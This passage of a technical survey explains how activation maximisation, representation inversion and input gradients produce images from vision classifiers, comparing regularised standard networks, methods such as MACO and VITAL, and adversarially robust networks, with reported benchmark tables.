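The architecture is part of the cause. Many convolutional layers move their filter two pixels at a time to shrink the map. A filter three pixels wide then covers every second pixel of a row twice and the others once. In two dimensions, some pixels fall under four filter positions and others under only one, so the gradient is stronger at a regular grid of pixels than at the pixels between them. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring activations, have a similar effect. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation but do not fully understand why the patterns form.

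The rest of the noise comes from what the network has learned. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues with mislabelled images showed that standard classifiers use fine patterns that people overlook, and an unconstrained search will find these patterns. The noise in an optimised image is therefore probably a mixture of features that the classifier uses and artefacts from its layers, and nobody can tell the two apart by looking.

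### Remedies

**Random transformations.** Before each gradient step, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes keep getting stronger. Olah and colleagues shift by up to 16 pixels, rescale by up to 5%, rotate by up to 5 degrees and shift again by up to 8 pixels. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so if the pattern raised a unit's activation before the shift, it lowers it afterwards, and over many steps the two effects cancel. For a linear unit, random shifts amount to blurring the weight vector.

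**Smoothness penalties.** The search can instead maximise $f(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$, where the total variation TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect, but both methods also weaken real edges. *Hypersolid* (2026) still uses both to invert representations. It starts from a 28 × 28 image and enlarges it in stages to 224 × 224, with a total-variation penalty throughout and a slight blur every 50 steps.

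**Fourier parameterisation.** A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. Olah and colleagues optimise the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, rescaled so that all frequencies have equal energy in natural images. They also replace red, green and blue with three mixtures that are uncorrelated in the training set. The network, the unit and the set of possible images stay the same, but a step in the new coordinates changes broad structures far more than fine ones.

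In the linear example, the rescaling multiplies each part of the picture by its variance in photographs. The smooth part becomes 100 × 1 = 100 and the checkerboard becomes 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, so the checkerboard almost disappears. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different peaks.

**Learned image generators.** The search can also use a generative model $G$, a network that turns a short code $z$ into a realistic image. It maximises $f(G(z))$ over $z$, so every candidate looks roughly like a photograph. Neukirch and Vielhaben's *FeatInv* (2025) is a related method that uses a diffusion model to turn a classifier's feature maps back into natural-looking images.

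**A fixed magnitude spectrum.** The Fourier method stops working on large recent networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, then averaged their spectra. The pictures had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, a problem that did not occur with older networks such as VGG.

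Their method, MACO, describes each wave by its magnitude $r$ (how strong it is) and its phase $\varphi$ (where its crests lie). It sets every magnitude to the ImageNet average and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and $\tau$ crops the image at random and adds noise, the only two transformations MACO still needs. The idea comes from experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. On three networks, MACO's pictures were closer to real photographs of the class than the Fourier method's pictures were, and six other classifiers recognised them more often.

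### Separating the network from the prior

Each remedy adds a prior, an assumption about what images should look like. Olah and colleagues arrange the remedies by how strong this prior is. The search produces adversarial patterns if there is no prior, but a very strong one makes it amount to looking through the dataset, and the misleading correlations return. For example, a generator trained mostly on pictures of birds on grass may add grass to a picture of a unit that responds only to beaks. Fel and colleagues, as well as Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) in *VITAL*, reject learned generators because nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network being visualised.

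The linear unit shows that simple priors have the same problem to a lesser degree. Multiplying the weights by the variance of photographs, as the Fourier parameterisation does, gives a picture of how photographs tend to differ when the unit's activation is high. This is useful, but the picture partly reflects the photographs rather than the unit. MACO goes further in one respect, because it fixes the magnitudes. The best phases for a linear unit are then the phases of $w$, and the strength of each weight has no effect on the image, so the checkerboard would appear equally faint whether its weight was 3 or 0.001.

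Fel and colleagues measured a related trade-off on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. Removing MACO's random crop, noise and the mask that hides unimportant regions raised the average class score from 5.12 to 11.7, but moved the images further from real photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature. Engstrom and colleagues warn that regularisation may also suppress useful features of the representation.

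This matters most for standard networks, because the fine patterns that a smoothness prior removes include some that the classifier relies on. A clean picture of a unit in such a network may therefore be accurate in what it shows but omit much of what drives the unit. Robust networks can produce recognisable images without any of these remedies.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch by a vector, and combines information across patches in each layer. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) treated one coordinate of these vectors as a unit and maximised its sum over all patches. They combined a total-variation penalty with random shifts, colour changes and noise.

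Ghiasi and colleagues got readable pictures from the feed-forward layers, which have 3,072 coordinates in the model they mainly used. The keys, queries and values, which control how patches exchange information, have only 768 and gave mostly high-frequency patterns. The researchers suggest that these smaller vectors hold too many concepts for each coordinate to stand for just one. They obtained pictures from 38 transformer models in total and checked each against the photographs that most activated the same unit.

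Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same Fourier recipe to three convolutional networks and a transformer. All four gave red and black spots for the ladybird class, but the transformer's pictures were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the difference to the transformer's architecture, but it could equally be that the recipe suits convolutional networks better. This is more plausible because Ghiasi and colleagues used other regularisers and found that transformers gave better image backgrounds than convolutional networks.

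### Methods from 2025 and 2026

VITAL optimises an image to match the activations of reference images, rather than to maximise a unit's activation. The reference images are random photographs of the class or, for an inner unit, the image patches that activate it most. In several layers, VITAL sorts each channel's activations separately for the generated image and the reference images, then changes the generated image until the two sorted lists match. If a channel is active in only a few places in real photographs, a picture that repeats its pattern everywhere gets a worse score. For inner units, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the target, so that grass in the reference patches does not end up in the picture of a beak.

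Görgün and colleagues compared it with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion, which also uses feature statistics but cannot visualise inner units. In the table, "own network" is the share of pictures that the visualised network assigns to the intended class. CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, classified the same pictures. FID measures the distance from real images, and lower is better.

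| Network | Method | Own network | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% | 422.44 |
| ResNet-50 | MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 360.74 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% | 35.76 |
| ResNet-50 | VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 58.79 |
| ResNet-50 | Real photographs | – | 69.11% | – |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | Fourier | 25.30% | 1.67% | 990.51 |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | MACO | 44.33% | 3.93% | 946.96 |
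| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | VITAL | 99.80% | 68.17% | 126.29 |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | Real photographs | – | 64.78% | – |

The 58 participants in a study also rated VITAL's pictures as clearer. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a class picture, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

VITAL scores well partly because it matches the features of real photographs of the class, which makes its results resemble the class. Görgün and colleagues admit that FID is aligned with their objective. The reference photographs are a strong prior too. MACO's low scores also deserve some caution. Fel and colleagues reported that other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of MACO's pictures for a ResNet, but here the visualised ResNet itself recognised only 29%. The two tests used different versions of the network and different image sizes, so settings seem to matter a great deal.

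Two papers extend the methods to newer targets. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes EnergyDPS and tests it on 100 random sparse-autoencoder features. In a blind comparison, four people and two AI models rated its images clearer than MACO's. Six raters is a small sample, and a stronger prior can make images clearer without making them more faithful. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts activation maximisation to latent diffusion models, which generate images in a compressed space, and runs the search in that space.

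The result that bears most directly on robust networks comes from Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. They obtained natural-looking images from CLIP models without robust training and without a learned generator. CLIP maps images and captions to vectors, and the search maximises the similarity between the image's vector and that of a caption such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". The image is a sum of components $P_r$ at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, all optimised at once:

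$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

The optimisation takes only 100 steps, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise. Optimising the pixels directly produced adversarial patterns. Shifts, noise and an ensemble of three CLIP models gave the images some structure, and building each image as a sum of components at multiple resolutions made them coherent. The power in the resulting images was inversely proportional to the square of spatial frequency, as it is in photographs.

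The evidence is mostly images, and Fort and Whitaker used extra captions to produce some of them. They gave some captions positive weights to improve the rendering style, and gave "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight to keep the caption's text out of the picture. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Still, the images are good enough to show that a recognisable picture is not by itself a sign of robust training.

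Fort and Whitaker say they lack a full theory of why summing components at different resolutions works. Part of the explanation is probably the same as for the Fourier parameterisation. The sum can still represent any image, because the finest component could do so alone. But each pixel of a coarse component receives the summed gradient from a whole block of the image. A checkerboard pattern in the gradient cancels in that sum, while a smooth pattern adds up, so the optimisation builds broad structures first.

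## Optimising images on robust networks

Plain gradient ascent on a robust network produces recognisable images without the random transformations, smoothness penalties or Fourier coordinates used to make a standard network's units readable. Engstrom and colleagues showed this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They also used gradient descent to recover a photograph's content from its representation, which fails on a standard ResNet-50. Their main examples come from the robust network trained on Restricted ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0.

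### Maximising one coordinate

For a coordinate $i$ of the representation and a starting image $x_0$, the search looks for

$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_{\delta}\; R(x_0 + \delta)_i$$

with 200 PGD steps of length 1. The nominal limit on $\delta$ is 1,000, which has no effect, because two images of 224 × 224 pixels can be at most $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ apart. The search can therefore move an image by up to 200, about 67 times as far as any perturbation the network met in training. The starting images were random test photographs, random noise and, for some pictures, a plain grey image.

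On the robust network, maximising each coordinate produced the same concept, such as stripes or red limbs, from every starting image, including noise unlike anything in the training set. This consistency is informative because different starting images could have led to different local maxima. However, a coordinate may also respond to a second pattern that the searches missed, since each search follows the gradient.

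A search can also produce patterns that never activate the unit in practice. To check for this, Engstrom and colleagues picked two coordinates at random and found the three test photographs that activated each one most. These contained the same concept as the optimised picture. Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, repeated the check on two other robust networks. The photographs that most activated a coordinate with frog-like features were all frogs, and those for a coordinate with a starfish texture were all starfish. Both checks cover only a handful of units. Boychev's examples also suggest that some coordinates in the penultimate layer detect just one class, in which case a picture of the unit shows little more than a picture of the class would.

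On the standard ResNet-50, the same search gave only abstract patterns or images close to their starting points.

### Comparison with regularised pictures

Standard networks give their worst pictures without regularisation, so Engstrom and colleagues also looked at regularised ones. They used random shifts and rotations to visualise a standard VGG16, the architecture they found gave the best pictures among the modern standard networks. They also reproduced pictures of GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, that Olah and colleagues had made using Fourier coordinates and decorrelated colours. Both sets look much better than raw gradient ascent on a standard network, but the individual coordinates still do not show clear concepts. Olah and colleagues had already written that the neurons in this layer of GoogLeNet "do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas".

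This comparison changes the architecture as well as the training. It includes neither a regularised standard ResNet-50 nor a robust VGG16, and it shows only four coordinates of the standard VGG16. The researchers also judged the image quality themselves. Regularisers have improved since then. VITAL, a 2025 method that matches the activations of reference images, gives clearer pictures of standard units, though it uses real photographs as a guide. The gap between robust networks and regularised standard ones is therefore probably narrower than it looked in 2019. The finding that robust networks need no regulariser does not depend on the size of that gap.

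### Recovering an image from its representation

Representation inversion, which Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robust training set, changes a source image $x_1$ to match the representation of a target image $x_2$:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

Engstrom and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of length 1. On the standard network, the representation ended up nearly identical to the target's, but the image still looked like the source. If the source shows a fish and the target a dog, the result is a picture of a fish that the classifier's last step cannot distinguish from the dog. On the robust network, the result had the target's main features, though it did not match the target exactly. This happened when starting from several different photographs and from noise.

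They then repeated the search with a limit on how far the image could move, and measured the remaining distance to the target's representation as a fraction of that representation's length. On the standard network, the image's representation came close to the target's while the image stayed near the source. On the robust network, a close match required a limit far above the training budget of 3.0. Even under a tight limit, when the match was poor, the changed image contained visible features of the target.

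The size of the limit matters because adversarial training only trains the network to be stable within 3.0 of the training images. A network could be stable within that distance and still let a slightly larger change turn the fish's representation into the dog's. The search found no such change, which suggests that training on small perturbations also alters the network's behaviour under much larger ones. As with any PGD attack, gradient descent may have missed closer matches.

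The linear unit from the previous section shows how a network can match a target without the image resembling it. Its weights were $w = u + 3v$, with $u$ a smooth pattern and $v$ a fine checkerboard, and photographs varied a hundred times more along $u$ than along $v$. Suppose the target differs from the source by 20 along $u$ and not at all along $v$, so the unit's activation has to rise by 20. Starting from the source, gradient descent finds the smallest change that achieves this:

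$$\delta = \frac{20\,w}{\|w\|_2^2} = 2u + 6v.$$

The change to the image has length 6.3, but it recovers only a tenth of the smooth difference and adds a checkerboard that no photograph contains. For a unit with weights $u$ alone, the required change is $\delta = 20u$, which has length 20 and recovers the whole difference. The search has to go three times as far, and it ends with an image that looks like the target. Engstrom and colleagues observed both effects in the deep networks.

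"Invertible" has a weaker meaning here than in mathematics. An image has 150,528 numbers and its representation has 2,048, so a huge number of images share, or nearly share, each representation, and the search returns one of them. The experiments show that gradient descent on a robust network tends to find a recognisable one, but not that all of these images look alike or that human viewers would always recognise the ones the search finds.

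### Unseen classes, blended images and added stripes

The robust network was trained only to tell nine kinds of animal apart, but its representation keeps visual information that this task does not require. Engstrom and colleagues inverted the representations of photographs from ImageNet classes outside those nine, and of structured random patterns, starting from noise each time. The results again resembled the targets.

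Inversion also makes it possible to blend two images. For a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the search looks for an image whose representation lies part of the way from one to the other:

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_x \big\|\lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda) R(x_2) - R(x)\big\|_2.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives a sequence of five images. Averaging the pixels of two photographs produces "ghosting", in which both pictures are visible at once, as in a double exposure. The robust network's blends changed gradually from one object into the other without ghosting. The standard network's blends looked much like the pixel averages where the search started.

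Robust networks produce such blends because nearby representations tend to belong to similar-looking images. Exact invertibility alone would not be enough. Some networks are invertible by design, so a formula recovers every input perfectly, but moving in a straight line between two of their representations does not give meaningful images in between. In image generators, nearby representations also tend to give similar-looking images, but this covers only images they can generate, whereas inversion can be applied to any two photographs.

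The last experiment adds a feature to an existing photograph. The search maximises one coordinate as before, but stops as soon as that coordinate exceeds all the others in the representation. Most of the photograph stays the same, and stripes or red limbs appear on it without visible seams. Engstrom and colleagues call the stopping rule a heuristic. One weakness is that a coordinate whose values are usually small has to rise far above its normal range before it exceeds the rest, so the rule will change some photographs much more than others.

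### Robustness as a prior

Engstrom and colleagues explain these results by treating adversarial training as a way to choose a prior. The allowed perturbations are the changes the network must learn to ignore. If people ignore them too, the network shares an invariance with human vision, which pushes it towards features that people also use. Network designers have long made a similar choice by using convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

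In Goh's formula for linear features, an ℓ2 attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ lowers a feature's correlation with the label by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sigma$. The mixed unit $u + 3v$ has $\|w\|_2 = 3.16$ and $\sigma = 10.0$, so a budget of 3 lowers its correlation by 0.95, which is nearly all the usefulness any feature can have. The same budget lowers the correlation of the smooth unit $u$ by only 0.30. The checkerboard $v$ hardly affects the unit's response to photographs but more than triples the damage an attacker can do, so adversarial training strongly favours removing it.

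Engstrom and colleagues say their images depend only on the model and introduce no additional bias. This is true of the search, but the choice of norm and budget before training built a prior into the model's weights. A different norm would have suppressed different patterns.

Moving the prior into the network makes the picture a better guide to the network that produced it. A smoothness penalty removes the checkerboard from a picture of a standard unit, but the unit still responds to checkerboards, and an attacker can exploit this. When adversarial training removes the checkerboard from the picture, the unit also stops responding to it.

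The disadvantage of visualising the robust ResNet-50 is that it is a different network from the standard one, and considerably less accurate. A clear picture of one of its units does not show which patterns the standard ResNet-50 relies on, so anyone who has to explain a standard classifier already in use cannot visualise a robust one instead. The pictures also do not show that networks learn human-like concepts without robust training, because that training deliberately discouraged the alternatives.

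The prior explains only part of what appears in the pictures. An ℓ2 ball contains no information about stripes or limbs, which the network learned from photographs and labels. The prior only removed some of the patterns that would otherwise have competed with these features. Fort and Whitaker used the alternative approach of keeping the prior in the search, and produced images from CLIP models without robust training.

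### Measuring the difference

The 2019 evidence consists almost entirely of pictures for readers to judge. Boychev quantified some of it using two robust networks, each compared with a standard network trained under the same conditions. One was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The other was a ResNet-50 trained on 150 ImageNet classes, at 128 × 128 pixels, with a budget of 1.5.

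Boychev scored each inversion by passing the target and the recovered image through Inception V3, a separate image classifier, and measuring the ℓ2 distance between their activations in a middle layer. The table gives two distances per network, one for each set of inverted images in his paper. The last column gives the FID, which measures distance from real images. He computed it for images that maximise a class score, not for inversions or single units.

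| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Inversion distances | FID of class images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.2% | 0.36% | 30.1 and 30.07 | 152.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 85% | 64.6% | 20.05 and 21.18 | 88.25 |
| 150 ImageNet classes | Standard | 70.1% | 0.88% | 23.3 and 26.75 | 237.53 |
| 150 ImageNet classes | Robust | 55.8% | 35.4% | 12.84 and 14.91 | 81.2 |

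The robust network's inversions were about a third closer to their targets on CIFAR-10 and about 45% closer on the ImageNet classes. These figures cover only the few images the paper displays, and there is no baseline, such as the distance between two unrelated photographs, for judging how close 12.84 is. The FID scores are more reliable because they use at least 9,000 images per network. They also show how far the robust network's images remain from photographs, since real images score 5.39 and 7.62 on the same test.

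### Training a decoder

One can also train a decoder, a second network that turns features back into images, instead of searching for each image separately. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues did this in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2022) for standard and robust versions of three classifiers. They kept each classifier's weights fixed and trained a decoder whose architecture mirrored the classifier's.

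The training loss had up to three parts. The pixel loss compares the colour values of the original and the reconstruction, and the feature loss compares their features. The adversarial loss comes from another network trained to distinguish reconstructions from photographs, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN).

A decoder trained on photographs has a strong prior and can add plausible details that the features do not contain. This is a serious problem when using its images to explain a single network. It matters less when comparing two networks, because the decoders for the standard and robust features share the same design and training, so a difference in image quality should come from the features.

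The table uses three measures of quality. PSNR expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels, and higher is better. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS is a distance between the activations that two images produce in a trained network, so lower is better.

| Classifier and decoder losses | Features | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pixel | Standard | 17.56 | 0.454 | 0.624 |
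| AlexNet, pixel | Robust | 19.90 | 0.505 | 0.596 |
| AlexNet, pixel, feature and GAN | Standard | 15.06 | 0.307 | 0.547 |
| AlexNet, pixel, feature and GAN | Robust | 17.23 | 0.358 | 0.567 |
| VGG-16, pixel and feature | Standard | 18.35 | 0.466 | 0.327 |
| VGG-16, pixel and feature | Robust | 21.06 | 0.538 | 0.225 |
| WideResNet-28-10, pixel and feature | Standard | 17.38 | 0.59 | 0.255 |
| WideResNet-28-10, pixel and feature | Robust | 22.14 | 0.81 | 0.232 |

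Robust features gave better reconstructions on every measure except the LPIPS of AlexNet with all three losses, which was slightly worse. The largest gain, 4.8 decibels for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, means the squared error fell to about a third. The reconstructions are still rough, since a PSNR of 19.9 corresponds to a typical error of about a tenth of the full range of colour values.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also ran the direct search of Engstrom and colleagues on the robust AlexNet's features. The search reached a PSNR of 16.72, an SSIM of 0.181 and an LPIPS of 0.63, all worse than the decoder's results for the same features. The decoder for standard features also had a better SSIM and LPIPS than the direct search on robust ones, though a worse PSNR. A standard network's features must therefore contain a good deal of information about the image, and when gradient descent fails to recover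 an image, the network has not necessarily discarded that information.

### Budget, layer and architecture

The same paper gives the clearest evidence on the effect of the training budget. It compares five AlexNets that differ only in their ℓ2 budget. The paper lists these budgets as 0.5/255 to 4/255, but they are more likely 0.5 to 4 on the usual scale, because it gives an attack step length of 0.5, about 40 times a budget of 3/255. Each decoder was trained with all three losses on a subset of ImageNet, which may be why the scores are lower than in the table above.

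| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 53.69% | 13.12 | 0.20 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 14.41 | 0.26 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 15.5 | 0.30 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 39.83% | 15.53 | 0.26 | 0.629 |
| 4 | 36.31% | 15.61 | 0.25 | 0.644 |

PSNR improves little beyond a budget of 2, while SSIM and LPIPS get worse. Even a small budget helps considerably and lowers clean accuracy by less than 4 points. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues chose a budget of 3 for their other experiments as the best compromise, although a budget of 2 gave better SSIM and LPIPS and the PSNR differed by only 0.03. They also found that an intermediate budget worked best with a ResNet-18. Too large a budget probably forces the network to ignore details that people can see, so its features can no longer reproduce them.

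The choice of layer matters because some layers compress the image far more than others. The representation that Engstrom and colleagues inverted has about one number for every 73 colour values. The decoders worked on earlier layers, with one number for every 16 colour values in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and two for every three in the VGG-16 layer. But the number of activations does not explain why standard features are hard to invert. The WideResNet layer has 40,960 numbers for an image with only 3,072 colour values, so it does not need to lose anything, yet the standard version of that layer gave a PSNR of only 17.38.

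These layer comparisons are confounded, because the architecture, the dataset and the type of adversarial training changed along with the layer. The robust AlexNet had ℓ2 adversarial training, while the VGG-16 and the WideResNet had ℓ∞. The benefit appears in all three, so it does not depend on one norm or on residual networks such as the ResNet-50. But the results cannot show which of these factors made the gain twice as large for the WideResNet as for AlexNet.

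Robust features also gave better reconstructions at new image sizes. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues enlarged ImageNet photographs up to ten times and passed them through the AlexNet and its decoder without further training. Enlarging adds no detail, so reconstruction should become easier. With robust features, PSNR rose from 17.23 at the original size to 23.96 at ten times the size. With standard features, it fell from 15.06 to 13.10, and the reconstructions were severely distorted.

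### Less information, but better inversions

Robust training is supposed to make a network ignore things, so it seems odd that more of the image can be recovered afterwards. The oddity is sharper in the theory of the information bottleneck, which holds that a good representation $z$ should keep what it needs to predict the label $y$ and discard everything else about the image $x$. Formally, it minimises

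$$-I(z, y) + \beta\, I(z, x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to compress. In 2021, Terzi, Achille and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, argued that robust networks do carry less information, provided one measures the information that the classifier can actually use.

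Ordinary mutual information is not useful here because $I(z, x)$ is infinite for continuous inputs if the network has no randomness and is exactly invertible, even if most of the image affects $z$ only in the tenth decimal place. Terzi and colleagues therefore used *effective information*. They added random noise to the network's weights, with more noise on the weights that matter least to the loss, and counted only the information about the image that survives in the noisy representation. The noise represents the randomness of training on small batches of images, which constantly disturbs the weights, so a classifier can hardly rely on details that such disturbances erase.

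For images made up of $d$ colour values, effective information is approximately

$$I_{\text{eff}}(x; z) \approx H(x) - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{(2\pi e)^d}{|F_{z|x}|}\Big].$$

$H(x)$ is the entropy of the images, which does not depend on the network. $F_{z|x}$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the noisy representation reacts to small changes in the image. The effective information shrinks as $F_{z|x}$ shrinks. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to the worst small change, and for small budgets this amounts to penalising the largest eigenvalue of the sensitivity matrix at each image. Training on images with random Gaussian noise is less efficient, because it penalises only the average sensitivity over all directions and can leave the network highly sensitive in some of them.

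A robust network can have less effective information and still allow its representations to be inverted, as an example with a single number shows. Suppose the representation is $z = ax$ plus noise of standard deviation $s$. The Fisher information is $a^2/s^2$, so halving $a$ divides it by four and removes $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 4 = 1$ bit of effective information. Without the noise, $x = z/a$ recovers the input exactly for any nonzero $a$. Effective information describes the noisy case, while representation inversion is normally done without noise.

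This removes the contradiction but does not explain why robust features invert *better*. The unit with the checkerboard suggests a reason. Changing its weights from $u + 3v$ to $u$ reduces its squared sensitivity from 10 to 1, while the variance of its response to photographs falls only from 100.09 to 100. The unit no longer responds to a pattern that photographs hardly contain, so gradient descent can no longer use that pattern to match a target without changing what the image shows. This lost sensitivity would explain both the measured loss of information and the better inversion.

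A trained decoder also does better with robust features, even though it does not search for shortcuts, so this result needs some further explanation. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues attribute it to robust features being less entangled with one another. This is plausible, but their quality scores do not test it directly.

In experiments that supported their account, Terzi and colleagues found that the weights of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 tolerated more noise as the training budget grew, which means that the weights held less information about the training set. They also found that a linear classifier did better on robust features than on standard ones when the new task differed enough from the original. This is what one would expect if robust features keep visual information that the original task did not need, and it agrees with the successful inversions of unseen classes.

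They also changed the inversion procedure to show what the classifier can use. An *effective image* is made by matching a representation computed with noisy weights, so it lacks the details that the noise erases. Some of these images revealed features that are robust but not good. On CIFAR-10, for example, green is strongly associated with frogs, and robust training does not discourage a feature that depends on it, because no small perturbation turns a green picture brown.

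Inverting a network after adding noise to its weights once gave visibly better images and took roughly 200 steps to converge, compared with 8,000 for the ordinary method. Terzi and colleagues suggest that the noise helps the optimiser escape local minima. If so, some flaws in ordinary inversions come from the optimiser rather than from anything missing in the representation.

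## Input gradients and why robust training aligns them with objects

Activation maximisation, representation inversion and PGD attacks all change an image by following an input gradient. The recognisable pictures they produce with robust networks are therefore evidence about those networks' gradients, which people can also look at directly. Researchers call gradients *perceptually aligned* when they highlight what people see as relevant in an image.

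The gradient of a class score shows which small changes to the image would raise that score fastest, not how much each pixel contributes to it. Suppose a network's dog score rises with the brightness of the dog's eyes up to 0.5 and then levels off. If the eyes in a photograph have a brightness of 0.8, the gradient there is zero, even though painting them black would lower the score.

Many papers use the gradient of the loss instead. For the usual cross-entropy loss and an image with label $y$,

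$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -\nabla_x s_y + \sum_c p_c\,\nabla_x s_c,$$

where $s_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $p_c$ its probability according to the network. Following this gradient lowers the score of the correct class relative to the others, especially those with a high probability.

### Gradient maps and large perturbations

Tsipras and colleagues displayed loss gradients as images, clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. On CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, these images looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for robust networks.

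A linear classifier shows how this can happen, because the gradient of its score is the weight vector for every image. Tsipras and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with budget $\varepsilon$, a pixel is worth using only if its correlation with the label exceeds roughly $\varepsilon$. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that had almost no correlation with the label. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 removed those weights and cut the sum of absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7. This sum determines how far such an attacker can move the score.

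Tsipras and colleagues also used PGD to follow the gradients of deep networks far beyond the training budget, raising the loss without aiming at any particular class. With the ℓ2 networks, PGD could move an image by up to 40 on Restricted ImageNet, where the training budget was 1, and by up to 4.7 on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.314. With robust networks, the images took on features of another class and could often pass for members of it, while with standard networks they looked like noisy copies of the original.

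This result also suggests that the network's robustness is real, because a gradient that leads to a convincing picture of another class is clearly useful to an attacker. Some other networks resist PGD only because their gradients are useless to an attacker, and a different kind of attack then breaks them.

Averaging the pixels of the original and perturbed images in different proportions gave plausible intermediate images, probably because the two share most of their layout. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured a link between robust training and GAN training, since both combine a minimisation with a maximisation. They described all these experiments as exploratory.

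### One classifier for several image tasks

If following the gradient adds features of a class, a robust classifier can generate and edit images. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tried this with adversarially trained ResNet-50s. To generate an image of class $y$, they solved

$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y).$$

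The starting image $x_0$ is a blurry random pattern with the same average colours and correlations as the training images of that class. Because the start is random, results vary between runs. On ImageNet, the search took 60 steps of length 1 and could move up to 40 from $x_0$, compared with a limit of 3 on changes to images during training. The classifier was only 45% accurate, yet it produced recognisable images of many of the 1,000 classes.

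Santurkar and colleagues scored the images with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary from image to image. BigGAN and WGAN-GP are GANs, and BigGAN was the leading ImageNet generator at the time.

| Dataset | Real training images | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
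| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

The ImageNet score overstates the quality of the images. They are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers, including the one that computes the score. FID, where lower is better, is a fairer test here. The robust classifier scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4, so the robust classifier's images were still far from photographs.

The same search can fill in a damaged region. Santurkar and colleagues replaced a 60 × 60 patch with the image's average colour and minimised

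$$\mathcal{L}(x', y) + \lambda\,\|(x - x')\odot(1-m)\|_2,$$

where $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the second term penalises changes to the undamaged part. Many reconstructions resembled the original. Some differed from it but still looked plausible, and others were plainly wrong.

When a robust classifier was trained to distinguish only horses from zebras, raising its zebra score turned horses into zebras by adding stripes. An ℓ∞-trained version seemed to associate horses with blue sky, so raising its horse score did not turn a zebra into a horse. The gradient shows what the classifier uses, which is not always the object.

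Other applications included turning sketches into realistic animals and enlarging small images. The robust classifier's enlargements had a PSNR of 21.53 decibels, only slightly above the 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, although they looked sharper. A painting tool added grass or sky to a selected region by maximising one coordinate of the representation, as in unit visualisation.

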